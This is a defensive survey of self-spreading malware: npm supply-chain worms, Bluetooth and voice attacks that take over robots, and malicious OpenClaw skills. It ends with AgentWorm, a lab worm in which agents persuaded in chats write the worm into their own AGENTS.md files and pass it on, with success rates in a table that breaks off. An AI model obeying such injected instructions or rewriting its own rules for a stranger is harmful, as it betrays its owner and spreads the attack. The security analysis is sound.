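The Nx malware used coding agents to search machines it had already infected. Attackers have also used AI tools to get onto machines. In July 2025 an official release of Amazon's Q extension for a code editor reportedly included an outsider's instruction to delete users' files. Amazon said that an error in the code kept the instruction from running. In February 2026 someone reportedly used a stolen npm token to publish an unauthorised release of Cline, another coding agent. The release installed the agent OpenClaw on users' machines. Neither release was a worm. Signing could have helped more with the Cline package, which did not come from its maintainers, than with the Q extension, which went through Amazon's normal release process.

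Worms can also spread through the project files that coding agents read, as ChainDrop did. A worm known as testmetest used a similar method, and part of its attack relied on coding assistants running a project's files automatically. Researchers first reported it in October 2026, but some activity dated from July. ilSoftware.it's *GitHub, il malware si nasconde dove la ricerca non guarda* (2026), an Italian article, reports that JFrog researchers found the worm in 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 legitimate owners. Its malicious files were over 12 megabytes, too large for GitHub's code search to index, so searches for known fragments of the worm did not find them.

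A developer can run a coding agent in a sandbox, but the tools that manage the sandbox usually run outside it. On 8 October 2026, attackers published an infected version of the npm package for Tensorlake, a service that runs AI agents in isolated environments. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Shai-Hulud Burrows Into The Software Supply Chain* (2026), the malware ran as soon as someone installed the package, before any agent entered the sandbox. It could reach whatever the developer's own account could, including publishing tokens, without the attackers having to break Tensorlake's isolation. Researchers noticed the release after about 11 minutes.

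The Tensorlake malware also made cleaning up more dangerous, because under some conditions cancelling a stolen GitHub token could trigger code that erased the victim's home directory. CISA's advice to replace credentials still holds, but a victim should first disconnect the infected machine or remove the malware.

### What a check would have caught

A signature or attestation can expose a malicious release only if the attacker skipped a step that the genuine project always performs. The main cases divide along that line:

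| Release | Came through the normal release process? | Valid provenance? | What a check could have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | No, uploaded with a stolen token | No | No matching change in the source code |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | No, the worm used stolen credentials | No | A missing attestation, if the package normally had one |
| Trivy, March 2026 | Partly, through a hijacked service account | Not known | A version tag that now pointed to different code |
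| LiteLLM, March 2026 | No, uploaded with a stolen token | No | No matching release on GitHub |
| TanStack, May 2026 | Yes | Yes | Nothing in the provenance |
| LiteLLM, October 2026 | Yes | Signed, but built from the wrong source | The lookalike repository name in the build record |

TanStack's packages were found to be the first malicious ones on npm to have provenance, so the earlier Nx and Shai-Hulud packages did not have it. LiteLLM's malicious March releases probably lacked it too, because the attackers bypassed the project's workflows, which would have produced the attestation.

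In three of the six cases, a user who required an attestation from the project's own workflow would have rejected the release, provided that the project always supplied one, which most did not. The user's installer would also need a record of whether earlier versions had attestations, because a missing one is suspicious only if they did. After the March attack, LiteLLM did a more thorough check by hand, comparing the contents of its earlier packages with the matching source code on GitHub and publishing digests for the ones that agreed.

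TanStack is the hardest case because the attestation named the right project and workflow and the digest matched, so checking the provenance more strictly would not have helped. Only checking what the code did, or having a person approve each release, might have stopped it. Human approval would also have had to hold up against stolen logins. In October, LiteLLM required two engineers to approve a release, and the attacker had both of their tokens.

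The October LiteLLM release falls between these cases. Help Net Security reports that the container image's build record named Berri-AI/litellm as its source. A program that compared this with the expected name would have rejected the image, although a person could easily miss the extra hyphen. Checking the signature alone would not have revealed the substitution, because the genuine pipeline had signed the image. LiteLLM replaced its signing key on 23 October and in November moved to signing without a stored key. Signing this way prevents key theft, but the October attacker did not have to steal the key.

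After the March attack, Schneier (2026) wrote in *Python Supply-Chain Compromise* that securing such libraries would take many "really boring things", naming SLSA, Sigstore and SBOMs (lists of a program's components). The malicious TanStack releases met the SLSA standard, which shows the limit of that advice. It is still sound for simpler attacks, because attackers who can no longer upload directly have to compromise a workflow, which takes more work and leaves records in more places.

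### Short-lived credentials

Replacing long-lived tokens with trusted publishing would have blocked the route that attackers used against Nx and against LiteLLM in March, because there would have been no stored upload token to steal. But the attacker behind LiteLLM's October release used developers' accounts to change the workflow, which then published the package with its own credentials. That release is a counterexample to the claim in *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post from the software company Mozilla.ai, that with trusted publishing "a compromised developer account cannot be used to publish a malicious package".

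A short-lived credential can also do lasting damage before it expires. On 10 November 2026 an attacker began using 4,837 hijacked GitHub accounts to plant a password-stealing script in other people's projects. According to a Russian-language report, *Хакеры захватили 4837 аккаунтов GitHub и внедрили похититель секретов в тысячи репозиториев* (2026), Aikido found that the script had run in at least 1,806 repositories. Another company, SafeDep, counted 8,093 that had received malicious changes, whether or not the script ran.

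The script could exchange a workflow's temporary credentials for access to the project's cloud account, then create permanent keys or add new ways to log in. These keys and logins could keep working after the owner cancelled the original credentials. The attacker usually undid the visible changes within minutes and deleted the logs. One attacker controlled the campaign centrally, so it was not a worm, but the stolen credentials could be used to start one. About 50 of the accounts appeared to have permission to publish packages, according to AndreyEx's *Хакеры взломали 4800 аккаунтов GitHub, чтобы украсть учетные данные*.

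How well a short-lived credential limits damage therefore depends on what it allows. An attacker can do less harm with a credential that can upload one package than with one that can change who has access to a cloud account. Workflows that test outsiders' code should have neither kind of credential.

After the first Shai-Hulud wave, npm also required two-factor authentication for publishing from a developer's own machine, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*. A worm that has only a password or token cannot supply the second factor. However, some npm tokens can publish without one, and in October 2026 Trent still listed them among the things worms look for.

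### Pinned versions and waiting periods

A pinned dependency is one that a project requests by an exact version, ideally with its digest, instead of accepting the newest version. In March, LiteLLM's official container image used pinned dependencies, so it did not pick up the malicious PyPI versions. LiteLLM's build process did not pin Trivy, and that let the attackers in.

The October figures suggest that pinning already protects many users. Socket put LiteLLM's downloads at about 23 million a week, or roughly 230,000 in the 101 minutes that the malicious version, 1.107.0, was available. About 49,000 downloads were of that version, so if traffic was normal, around four in five were of other versions. Some of those users may have been on older versions for reasons other than pinning.

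Pinning to a digest is safer than pinning to a label, because attackers can move a label to a malicious version but cannot move a digest. Trivy's attackers moved 75 version tags, and in October the container tags "latest" and "main-stable" both pointed to LiteLLM's malicious image for over two hours. Pinning only postpones the risk, however, since projects eventually have to update to get security fixes.

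With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version younger than a set age, such as one or seven days. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, has a setting for this. In the cases where the times are known, registries removed the malicious versions within about five hours for Nx, two and a half hours for LiteLLM in March and under two hours for LiteLLM in October, so a one-day wait would have avoided all three.

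If everyone waits to install new releases, malware may go undiscovered. This was a greater concern in March 2026, when a user's crashing computer exposed the malware in LiteLLM, than it is now that security companies scan new releases automatically. They found the October version in six minutes and Tensorlake's in about 11, without waiting for victims to complain. Scanners can still miss well-hidden malware. testmetest went unreported for about three months, so waiting a few days would not have helped its victims.

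When some installers wait before using new releases, worms also spread more slowly among those who don't. In the example at the start of this section, R was 5. If 80% of installers adopted a one-day wait and the registry still removed infected releases after 5 hours, each release would get 4 installs an hour instead of 20, and R would fall to 1. Removing the releases slightly sooner would end the outbreak. Installers need an exception for urgent security fixes, and attackers will try to make malicious releases look like those fixes.

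### Install scripts and stolen data

Blocking scripts that run during installation would have stopped the first step of the attacks on Nx and Tensorlake. It would not have stopped either attack on LiteLLM, because that malware ran when Python started or when a program loaded the library. A check for declared install scripts can also miss other ways of running code. Some testmetest packages ran a command during installation through a configuration file for compiling software, without listing an install script.

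Blocking install scripts still reduces exposure, because many machines download packages that they never run. It also breaks packages that need to compile something on the user's machine, so a project usually has to allow a few by name. An attacker who takes over one of the allowed packages gets past the block.

Egress control can stop stolen data from leaving, depending on where the attacker sends it. LiteLLM's March and October malware sent data to lookalike internet addresses that LiteLLM did not own, so a build server that could contact only approved addresses would have blocked both. Nx's malware and Shai-Hulud sent data to GitHub, which a developer's machine normally has to reach. Installing packages on a machine or in a container that holds no publishing credentials is a stronger protection against these, because the worm finds nothing it can use to release the next infected version.

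## Robots that can infect other robots, to August 2026

The npm worms needed a victim's login to spread. A device that accepts setup commands from anything in radio range may not require one. Researchers built a worm for such a device, a smart lamp, nine years before anyone published a comparable flaw in humanoid robots. Since then, researchers have broken into robots by radio, over shared networks, through manufacturers' servers and by speaking to them. They have shown far less often that one robot can infect another, and nobody has publicly documented a robot-to-robot outbreak outside a test.

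### The smart-lamp worm, 2016

In *IoT Goes Nuclear* (2016), Ronen, O'Flynn and colleagues developed a worm for Philips Hue lamps and verified that it could spread from a lamp to its neighbours. The lamps communicate by ZigBee, a low-power radio standard for household devices. To spread the worm, an infected lamp had to remove a neighbouring lamp from its owner's network and then install new firmware on it.

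A Hue lamp was supposed to join a new network only if the requesting device was very close, which it judged by radio signal strength. A bug let the researchers skip this check, and they took over lamps from a passing car and from a drone. To install firmware, they also needed the key that lamps used to check updates, which was the same in every lamp. Boing Boing's *A lightbulb worm could take over every smart light in a city* (2016) quotes them as saying they extracted the key with equipment costing a few hundred dollars, without seeing any real updates.

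Philips used one symmetric key to both approve and check updates, rather than the private and public key pair used in code signing. Every lamp therefore contained the key an attacker needed to approve firmware for all the others, and anyone could buy a lamp and take it apart. With a public-key signature, the key extracted from a lamp could not have been used to spread the worm.

Whether the worm could cross a city depended on how densely people had installed the lamps. Ronen and colleagues used percolation theory, the mathematics of when scattered points join into one large cluster. For a city the size of Paris, about 105 square kilometres, they estimated that an outbreak would fizzle out with fewer than about 15,000 randomly placed lamps and spread everywhere with more. A radio range of 100 metres reproduces the figure. Each lamp then covers π × 100², or about 31,400 square metres, so the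 average number of neighbours in range is

15,000 × 31,400 / 105,000,000 ≈ 4.5

which is the known threshold for randomly scattered points. The reproduction number has a threshold of one because it assumes that infected systems keep meeting new ones. Lamps stay put, and a lamp's neighbours are often each other's neighbours too, so many of its contacts already have the worm.

By the same rough arithmetic, a warehouse of 10,000 square metres would reach the threshold with about 36 parked robots of a vulnerable model, each with a radio range of 20 metres. Fewer would be enough if the robots moved around and met new neighbours, while walls and switched-off radios would raise the number.

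Ronen and colleagues demonstrated lamp-to-lamp infection in an experiment, but they only calculated the city-wide outbreak. Real lamps cluster in some buildings and are absent from others. Philips fixed the proximity flaw before the paper came out. In the later journal version, Ronen and colleagues noted that standard Internet-based defences cannot monitor or stop such a worm, because it travels directly between devices.

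### Early attacks on industrial and service robots

In 2017, researchers from Trend Micro and the Politecnico di Milano took control of an ABB industrial arm through its network connections and made it move inaccurately. In 2018, the security company IOActive demonstrated ransomware on NAO, a small humanoid from SoftBank Robotics, and made the robot demand payment in bitcoin. In 2019, the Spanish company Alias Robotics built ransomware for Universal Robots arms, which are designed to work alongside people.

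These programs took over one robot at a time. In 2020, the Trend Micro and Milan researchers came closer to a robot worm. They showed in a laboratory that malware written in an industrial robot's own programming language could search a factory network for other targets and copy itself to them. The malware relied on the robots sharing a network, so segmentation would have confined it.

### UniPwn, September 2025

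Unitree Robotics, a Chinese company, sells humanoids and robot dogs at prices that universities and hobbyists can afford, so security researchers often test them. On 20 September 2025, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, an attack that works on Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) called it the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

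UniPwn uses the Bluetooth connection through which an owner's phone gives the robot a Wi-Fi name and password. The Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!) advisory *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) explains how several weaknesses combined. All the robots had the same built-in encryption key, which Makris had published in July. Anyone with that key only had to pass a check for a fixed word. The robot then put the Wi-Fi details into a system command without checking them, so an attacker could add their own commands, which the robot ran as root, the account with full control.

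Makris and Finisterre called the flaw wormable because an infected robot could search for other Unitree robots in Bluetooth range and take them over on its own. The claim is credible, since a robot's radio can send whatever a phone's can. But the proof of concept that Makris described to IEEE Spectrum only rebooted the robot. AHA! described a hypothetical attack in which someone takes over a robot at a hostage scene and walks it towards others to infect them.

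CISA's more cautious assessment in the CVE Program's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), the official record of the flaw, listed exploitation as proof of concept only and classed the attack as not automatable. The short range may explain that rating, because an attacker has to get a device near the first robot, but this does not rule out spread from there. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* reasonably argued that real-world spread would depend on how owners configure, patch and operate their robots.

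The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. According to AHA!, the company indicated in July that a fix might take years, then stopped replying. On 29 September, nine days after publication, Unitree announced on LinkedIn that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. AHA! checked recent updates on 7 October and found that they did not remove the flaw. Affected versions include Go2 firmware up to 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4.

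Makris was worried about a Go2 that Nottinghamshire Police in England had begun testing, and said the force had ignored his attempts to warn it. He also described how malware could persist on a robot by hiding in its start-up routine and blocking new firmware, which would make the malware hard for an owner to remove even after Unitree released a fix.

### UniBLEed, August 2026

By 2026 each G1 had its own key, and Unitree's cloud service controlled who could get it. Security researcher Olivier Laflamme spent about three months finding a way around this and published it as UniBLEed on 27 August 2026. CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026) lists the affected product as the G1 EDU, the research and teaching version, with firmware up to 1.5.2.

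Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, describes two ways in. One needed a connection to the robot's Ethernet port, where a chatbot service accepted files without proper checks and another service could then run them. The other worked by Bluetooth:

1. The G1 gave an encrypted copy of its key to any device that asked, without pairing.
2. Unitree's cloud service decrypted that copy for anyone with a free account, whether or not the account owned the robot.
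3. The key let the attacker change the robot's Wi-Fi settings and make it join a network that the attacker controlled.
4. A buffer overflow in the robot's Bluetooth software, the kind of memory flaw that the Morris worm exploited in 1988, let the attacker run commands as root.

Laflamme called this attack wormable too, and Novel Bits' *A "wormable" Bluetooth attack on humanoid robots* (2026) repeated that it could pass from one G1 to the next "and so on indefinitely". Laflamme tested it on two robots in one room, which is better evidence than there was for UniPwn but cannot show how a chain of infections would behave across a building. The attack also depended on Unitree's cloud to decrypt each new robot's key, so an infected G1 would have needed Internet access, directly or through the attacker, to infect its neighbour, though the neighbour itself could have been offline.

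Unitree handled Laflamme's report far better than the previous one. It added the missing ownership check to its cloud service in July 2026, before he published, and he praised its cooperation. Paganini puts Laflamme's reward at $5,000, while Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) gives $6,700.

The cloud check stopped strangers from obtaining a robot's key, but the flaws in the robot itself remained. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported on 28 August that owners could still recover the keys of their own robots, and that nobody had confirmed a fixed firmware version. Malware with access to an owner's account might still have been able to spread through that owner's fleet. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., Laflamme says Unitree released firmware 1.5.5.0 on 1 September, which reportedly blocks the attack, but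 he had not checked it himself.

### Spoken commands and the Shanghai demonstration

A robot that uses a language model to interpret speech can receive an injected instruction from anyone within earshot. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk at the Chaos Communication Congress in December 2025, Qu, Xu and Xiao of the security research firm DARKNAVY reported that one spoken or typed sentence could make a Unitree humanoid's language model run commands as root. The model's authority mattered as much as the wording, because a model that could choose only from a list of safe movements could not have run those commands.

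DARKNAVY is also the source of a claim that one robot infected another. At GEEKCon, a hacking contest in Shanghai, a robot hijacked by voice reportedly attacked another by short-range radio. Slashdot's *Researchers Show Some Robots Can Be Hijacked Just Through Spoken Commands* reports that the second robot had no network connection and was compromised within minutes. OODA Loop gives a similar account. By May 2026, Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* described the targets as including robots "not actively in use", which does not necessarily mean they were offline.

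These accounts are second-hand. Slashdot traces the story to the Chinese business news site Yicai, but *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* (Qiao, 2025) describes only one robot in Yicai's own demonstration. Qu took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute, and it rushed at the reporter swinging its fist. The abstract of the Hamburg talk doesn't mention spread between robots either. UniPwn makes the Shanghai result plausible, since it also worked on robots without a network connection, but the Shanghai demonstration is hard to assess without a technical account of how the infection passed between the robots.

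DARKNAVY found another weakness in the G1's handheld remote control, whose radio link has no encryption and only a weak check on who is sending. According to heise online's *39C3*, Unitree told the researchers that only its next generation of hardware can fix it. Robots already sold will therefore keep the flaw. An attacker could use it to steer a robot into somebody, but could not spread a worm through the remote-control link alone, because steering does not install software.

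Written instructions in a robot's surroundings can have a similar effect to spoken ones. In 2025 researchers at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and Johns Hopkins University used printed signs to redirect drones and driverless vehicles whose models interpret camera images. A robot with a speaker or screen could in principle pass a self-replicating prompt to another robot. The first robot's model would have to repeat the prompt accurately, and the second robot would have to follow instructions from another machine's voice or screen. No public test appears to have shown this.

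### Shared networks and fleet servers

A robot that trusts everything on its network is an easy target for other robots on it. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, published an advisory on the Vision 60, a four-legged robot that Ghost Robotics sells to armed forces and security teams. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., anyone on the robot's internal Wi-Fi could reach its control system without a login, watch its cameras and steer it. INCIBE listed no fix. The advisory doesn't describe a worm, but an infected laptop or a second robot on that Wi-Fi would have the same access.

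A manufacturer's server can reach robots far beyond a local network. In February, Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that the software engineer Sammy Azdoufal had extracted the security token proving he owned his DJI robot vacuum while trying to steer it with a games controller. DJI's servers accepted the token as proof that he owned nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries, and he could have watched through their cameras.

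Shark's vacuums had a similar flaw, which SharkNinja fixed on its servers in July 2026. Each vacuum had its own digital certificate, but an attacker could use a certificate taken from one to send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher, who uses the name tokay0, tested this only on two vacuums he had bought. Over 24 hours, he also saw the kind of reply linked to the command feature from about 674,000 serial numbers in one region, although Modern Robotics & A.I. cautions that this does not mean anyone hacked those devices.

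Qu and colleagues reported that a flaw in Unitree's cloud management service, combined with the language-model attack, gave complete control over any Unitree robot connected to the Internet. Nobody has published a case in which an attacker used a manufacturer's server to install self-copying malware on robots. CIIRC's *Cybersecurity of humanoid robots* notes that remote updates are now standard in humanoid systems, so an attacker who took over an update server could use it to distribute malware, as the NotPetya attackers did through M.E.Doc.

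### Laptops, USB drives, docks and tool connectors

Technicians connect laptops and USB drives to one robot after another. UniBLEed's Ethernet attack shows that a cable can be enough to take over a G1. An infected service laptop could therefore carry malware between robots that have no working radio, much as Iranian engineers carried Stuxnet across an air gap. No one has publicly demonstrated this on robots.

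*How secure are robots?* describes how the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW) protects its G1. Staff there do not use Bluetooth and keep the robot off the Internet. They never leave it unattended, because somebody could open the Ethernet ports by hand. These precautions suit one robot in a laboratory but would be hard to keep up with a hundred robots in a warehouse.

Docks and tool connectors are the most speculative route. A dock that only charges the battery cannot deliver a file, but some docks and tool changers also carry data, and several robots may use each in turn. If this equipment stored files or ran its own software, it could spread malware like a shared USB drive. No public test appears to have shown malware moving between robots this way.

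### Evidence of spread

| Route | Takeover of a robot | Spread to another robot |
|---|---|---|
| Bluetooth | Shown for UniPwn and UniBLEed | UniBLEed tested on two robots; DARKNAVY's test reported second-hand |
| Shared network | Shown on several makes | Shown for malware in a robot programming language, 2020 |
| Fleet server or cloud | Shown for DJI, Shark and Unitree | Commands passed on, but no self-copying malware |
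| Laptop, USB drive or cable | Shown by Ethernet on the G1 | Possible only |
| Dock or tool connector | No known case | Possible only |
| Speech or signs | Shown in tests | Possible only |

Every entry in the table comes from research. CraftedSignal noted that the UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw was not on the list of vulnerabilities known to have been used in real attacks. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had used the Shark flaw.

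The lack of known outbreaks is only modestly reassuring. A worm that travels by Bluetooth never crosses the office network, where security teams look for intruders. Robots may also have been too thinly spread for an outbreak so far. DARKNAVY estimated that Unitree had sold over 50,000 G1s, but a radio worm needs many of them close together. Most Unitree robot dogs went to research, education and consumers in 2024, according to an engineer interviewed by Qiao, and these buyers often own only one or two.

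Such weaknesses are common. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, released a database of published flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 assessed flaws over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required someone to touch the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, 127 had a confirmed fix. The counts depend on what researchers choose to examine, and cheap robots get more attention than expensive ones.

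### A key for each device and a person to approve pairing

If every device had had its own key, the lamp worm could not have approved firmware for other lamps, and UniPwn's attackers would not have had one key that opened every robot. Unitree's G1 in 2026 and Shark's vacuums did have separate credentials for each device, but these were not enough. Unitree's server gave the keys to people who did not own the robots, and Shark's server let one vacuum's certificate be used to command others. The server also has to check which device a credential belongs to and which devices it may control.

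Pairing that requires a person is hard for a worm to get past. The robot might accept setup commands only for a few minutes after somebody presses a button on its body, or require a code shown on its own screen. An infected robot nearby cannot press the button or read the code. Bluetooth also has a pairing method that needs no code or comparison, and it gives no protection against a stranger who connects first. The lamps used a proximity test in place of a person, and it failed because of a software bug.

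Button presses are a burden in a large fleet, so some operators would rather switch Bluetooth off after setup. In IEEE Spectrum, Alias Robotics founder Mayoral-Vilches recommended that owners of Unitree robots do this and keep the robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network. He said "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real", because the ordinary settings do not give owners enough control.

### Signed firmware and secure boot

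Signed firmware blocks malware that arrives as an update. A public-key signature would have stopped the lamp worm, which spread entirely through fake updates, but not UniPwn or UniBLEed, which made software already on the robot run the attacker's commands.

Restarting an infected robot clears malware that lives only in memory, and secure boot stops the robot from running altered software if the check covers the whole system. Many systems check only the first programs that start and leave start-up scripts and settings open to change, and Makris expected malware to hide there. Laflamme also warned that an attacker could replace the AI models on a G1, so a thorough check has to cover those files too.

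Secure boot shortens the time until clean-up, which lowers the reproduction number, but a neighbour can reinfect a restarted robot that still has the original flaw. An operator would need to isolate the robots or patch them all at the same time. Secure boot also gets in the way of customers who buy research robots to run their own software. They will switch it off unless they can add their own signing key.

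### ROS 2 security and Uptane

ROS 2 is the current version of the Robot Operating System, an open-source set of tools that many robots run on. Its programs exchange messages through a standard called DDS. ROS 2 has security features that give each program a certificate, encrypt the messages, and limit which messages each program may send or read. These features are off by default, so developers have to set up the certificates and permissions themselves.

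UniBLEed's Ethernet attack used DDS messages that needed no login, which controls of this kind are meant to prevent. These controls help most against an outsider on the network. They would do less against malware that already had root on the main computer, because it could usually read the certificates stored there and send any message the computer's own programs are allowed to send. A separate controller that rejects dangerous movements would still limit the harm.

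Uptane, which builds on The Update Framework, protects software updates for vehicles with two servers. One holds a list of all the firmware the maker has approved, signed with keys that can stay offline. The other is always online and decides which approved file each car should install. The car installs a file only if both servers list it. An attacker who takes over the online server can choose among approved files but cannot add a malicious one.

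A car has many small computers, some too weak to check every signature. In Uptane, a more capable computer does the full check and passes files on, and the weaker ones do at least a simpler check themselves. Robots have a similar layout, with one main computer and several motor controllers, so the design could suit them. It would protect a robot fleet against a hijacked update server, but it would not have stopped DJI's or Shark's flaws, which let outsiders send ordinary commands.

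### Stopping functions that malware cannot reach

A stop button that only sends a message to the robot's main computer is no use once malware controls that computer. During DARKNAVY's demonstration for Yicai, the robot stopped responding to its controller. An outsider on the Vision 60's Wi-Fi could send it commands, including the emergency stop. Laflamme said that an attacker could disable collision detection on the G1, which weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms).

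Industrial arms have long had emergency stops that cut power to the motors through circuits separate from the main software. Walking robots are harder to stop safely, because a humanoid without motor power falls over and may land on someone. One solution is a small separate controller that lowers the robot to the ground and runs software the main computer cannot alter.

Robots can also become hard to control without malware. NDTV's *Robot Malfunctions And Suffers 'Seizure' At China Conference* (2026) describes a humanoid at the World Robot Conference in Beijing in August 2026 that reportedly lost its remote-control connection, fell on its back and thrashed its limbs while engineers struggled to switch it off.

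Cutting motor power protects people nearby but may leave the main computer and its radios running, so an infected robot that can't move could still attack other robots. To stop the spread, the operator also has to switch off the computer or shield its radios.

### The Cyber Resilience Act and the Machinery Regulation

Two EU laws turn some of these defences into legal duties for anyone selling robots in the EU, including makers based elsewhere. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and can connect to a device or network, including lamps and robots. It entered into force on 10 December 2024, and most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. Makers will have to:

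- sell products without known exploitable flaws and with secure default settings;
- protect them against unauthorised access and tampering with their software;
- provide free security updates for a support period that is normally at least five years.

Breaches of these core requirements can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act's reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026 and covers products already on the market. A maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. These go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty would probably not have applied to UniPwn even if it had been in force, because the public record showed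 only a proof of concept.

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces a directive from 2006. Makers will have to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental and deliberate corruption. Connecting another device must not create a hazard, and the machine must keep evidence of any interference with its safety software. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by outsiders to cause danger. A robot would have trouble meeting that standard if a stranger could operate or block its emergency stop over Wi-Fi.

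Neither law will fix the robots already in use. The Cyber Resilience Act's design requirements will apply to a product sold before 11 December 2027 only if somebody substantially modifies it after that date. Owners can therefore lawfully keep using today's G1s, including the remote-control link that Unitree says only new hardware can fix.

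## Malicious skills and worms among OpenClaw agents, 2026

Criminals have uploaded hundreds of malicious skills for OpenClaw, an AI agent that tens of thousands of people run on their own computers. In 2026 researchers also built worms that spread between OpenClaw agents in the laboratory, and searched the agents' public forum for signs of worms outside it. As far as anyone has publicly shown, worms that spread between personal AI agents by persuasion have done so only in tests. Robots have also infected each other only in tests.

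### OpenClaw, ClawHub and Moltbook

OpenClaw is open-source software that turns a language model into a personal assistant. Owners install it on their own machine, connect it to a model of their choice, and message it through apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The agent can run shell commands, control a browser and edit files. According to *AgentWorm*, it carries out the model's tool calls by default without asking the owner, and the project's own usage data showed more than 40,000 active copies in April 2026.

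At the start of every session, OpenClaw loads plain text files into the system prompt, which holds the agent's standing instructions. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality and values, and AGENTS.md contains its working rules, including the steps to follow at start-up. The agent can edit these files itself, which lets it adapt to its owner, but OpenClaw does not check who asked for a change. If a stranger gets the agent to add an instruction to one of the files, OpenClaw loads it in every later session with the same authority as the owner's rules. Secure boot prevents this kind of tampering on devices that have it, but OpenClaw has no equivalent for its instruction files.

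ClawHub is OpenClaw's skill store. Anyone can publish there, and an installed skill has all the agent's privileges. *AgentWorm* reports that the store scanned uploads for malware automatically but required no human review, and that the agent ran skills without a sandbox or a signature check.

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports that it had tens of thousands of agents at its peak. An agent that regularly reads Moltbook takes in text from strangers, as does an agent whose owner has added it to a group chat.

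### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers were uploading malicious skills within weeks of OpenClaw's release. Unit 42 summarises the first counts, which security companies published in February 2026. Bitdefender found malicious content in about 17% of the skills it analysed, and Koi Security documented 341 malicious skills, more than 300 of which used the same method. Pogorelec (2026) reported a later count of more than 575 in *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS*, published on 10 November.

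These figures measure different things. Unit 42 gives no total for either February scan. Nothing shows that Bitdefender and Koi examined the same skills and agreed about each one. If they had, ClawHub would have held about 2,000 skills (341 ÷ 0.17). One publisher put identical malware into most of its skills, so the number of malicious skills overstates the number of attackers. Counts also depend on whether they include skills the store has already deleted, and on what each company considers malicious.

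The shared method was to claim falsely that the skill needed another program first, then send the agent to a web page whose instructions installed malware. On Macs the malware was usually Atomic macOS Stealer, an infostealer (a program that collects saved passwords and similar data for an attacker). A separate group of skills stole the private keys to cryptocurrency wallets and sent them out through Telegram. Egress control would have had trouble stopping that group, because many owners talk to their agents through Telegram. Some skills also scheduled a task that kept the attacker's connection open after the owner had removed the skill.

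ClawHub responded by having VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus programs, check new skills. It also added its own scanner, ClawScan, and blocked downloads of skills that the checks flagged. Unit 42 examined the store from February to May 2026 and still found five malicious skills that people could download:

- Two posed as assistants for users of TradingView, a financial charting site, and installed a Mac infostealer. They used the same false requirement as the February skills, but ClawHub's automatic audit passed one and gave no verdict on the other.
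- One added 22 megabytes of filler to the file that held its malicious instructions, because many scanners skip very large files. JFrog had reported this skill in March, and it was still available in mid-May.
- One gave financial advice and used links that earned its publisher a commission. It fetched the list of links from the publisher's site each time, so the publisher could change the recommendations at any moment.
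- One had agents pool cryptocurrency to launch a new token, which the operator bought first at the lowest price and could later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' activity for real demand.

OpenClaw deleted the five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. The news reached the general technology press on 25 June (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online*). ClawHub had announced on 1 June that NVIDIA would help screen skills and document what each one does. Documentation could help with the last two skills, which contained harmful instructions to the agent about the owner's money but nothing an antivirus program would recognise.

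Publisher signatures, which *AgentWorm* recommends for ClawHub, would have caught few of these skills. The npm worms used the stolen accounts of trusted developers, but the attackers apparently published these skills themselves, so a signature would have correctly identified them. Signatures would make banned publishers easier to recognise only if those publishers could not register again under another name. None of the skills that Unit 42 describes copied itself, so they were trojans rather than worms.

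### How AgentWorm spreads

Researchers at Peking University and four other universities built a worm that OpenClaw agents pass to each other. They called it ClawWorm in March 2026 and later renamed it. It is a self-replicating prompt like Morris II, but it also takes over the agent's own instruction files. It spreads in four steps:

1. An infected agent writes to another agent in a shared chat and presents the worm as a routine set-up step. The message contains the worm's text, links to a web page that has it, or recommends a skill that installs it.
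2. The victim's model accepts the request and writes the worm into its AGENTS.md file, once as a start-up step and once as a rule for taking part in chats.
3. At the next start, OpenClaw loads the file and the agent performs the worm's harmful task. In the tests this was collecting information about the computer, wasting its processing power, or fetching further orders from a web page.
4. The next time the agent is active in a shared chat, it follows the new rule and sends the worm to whoever is there.

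Like other self-replicating prompts, the worm needs no software flaw, because OpenClaw allows the agent to edit its own instructions.

The researchers ran unmodified copies of OpenClaw on an isolated network, with a simulated chat channel between them. They ran 50 trials of each combination of three routes, three harmful tasks and five models, or 2,250 in all. A trial succeeded only if the worm wrote itself into the file, ran after a restart and then passed itself on. The infected agent had three attempts, each with up to eight conversational turns.

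| Model | Web page | Skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
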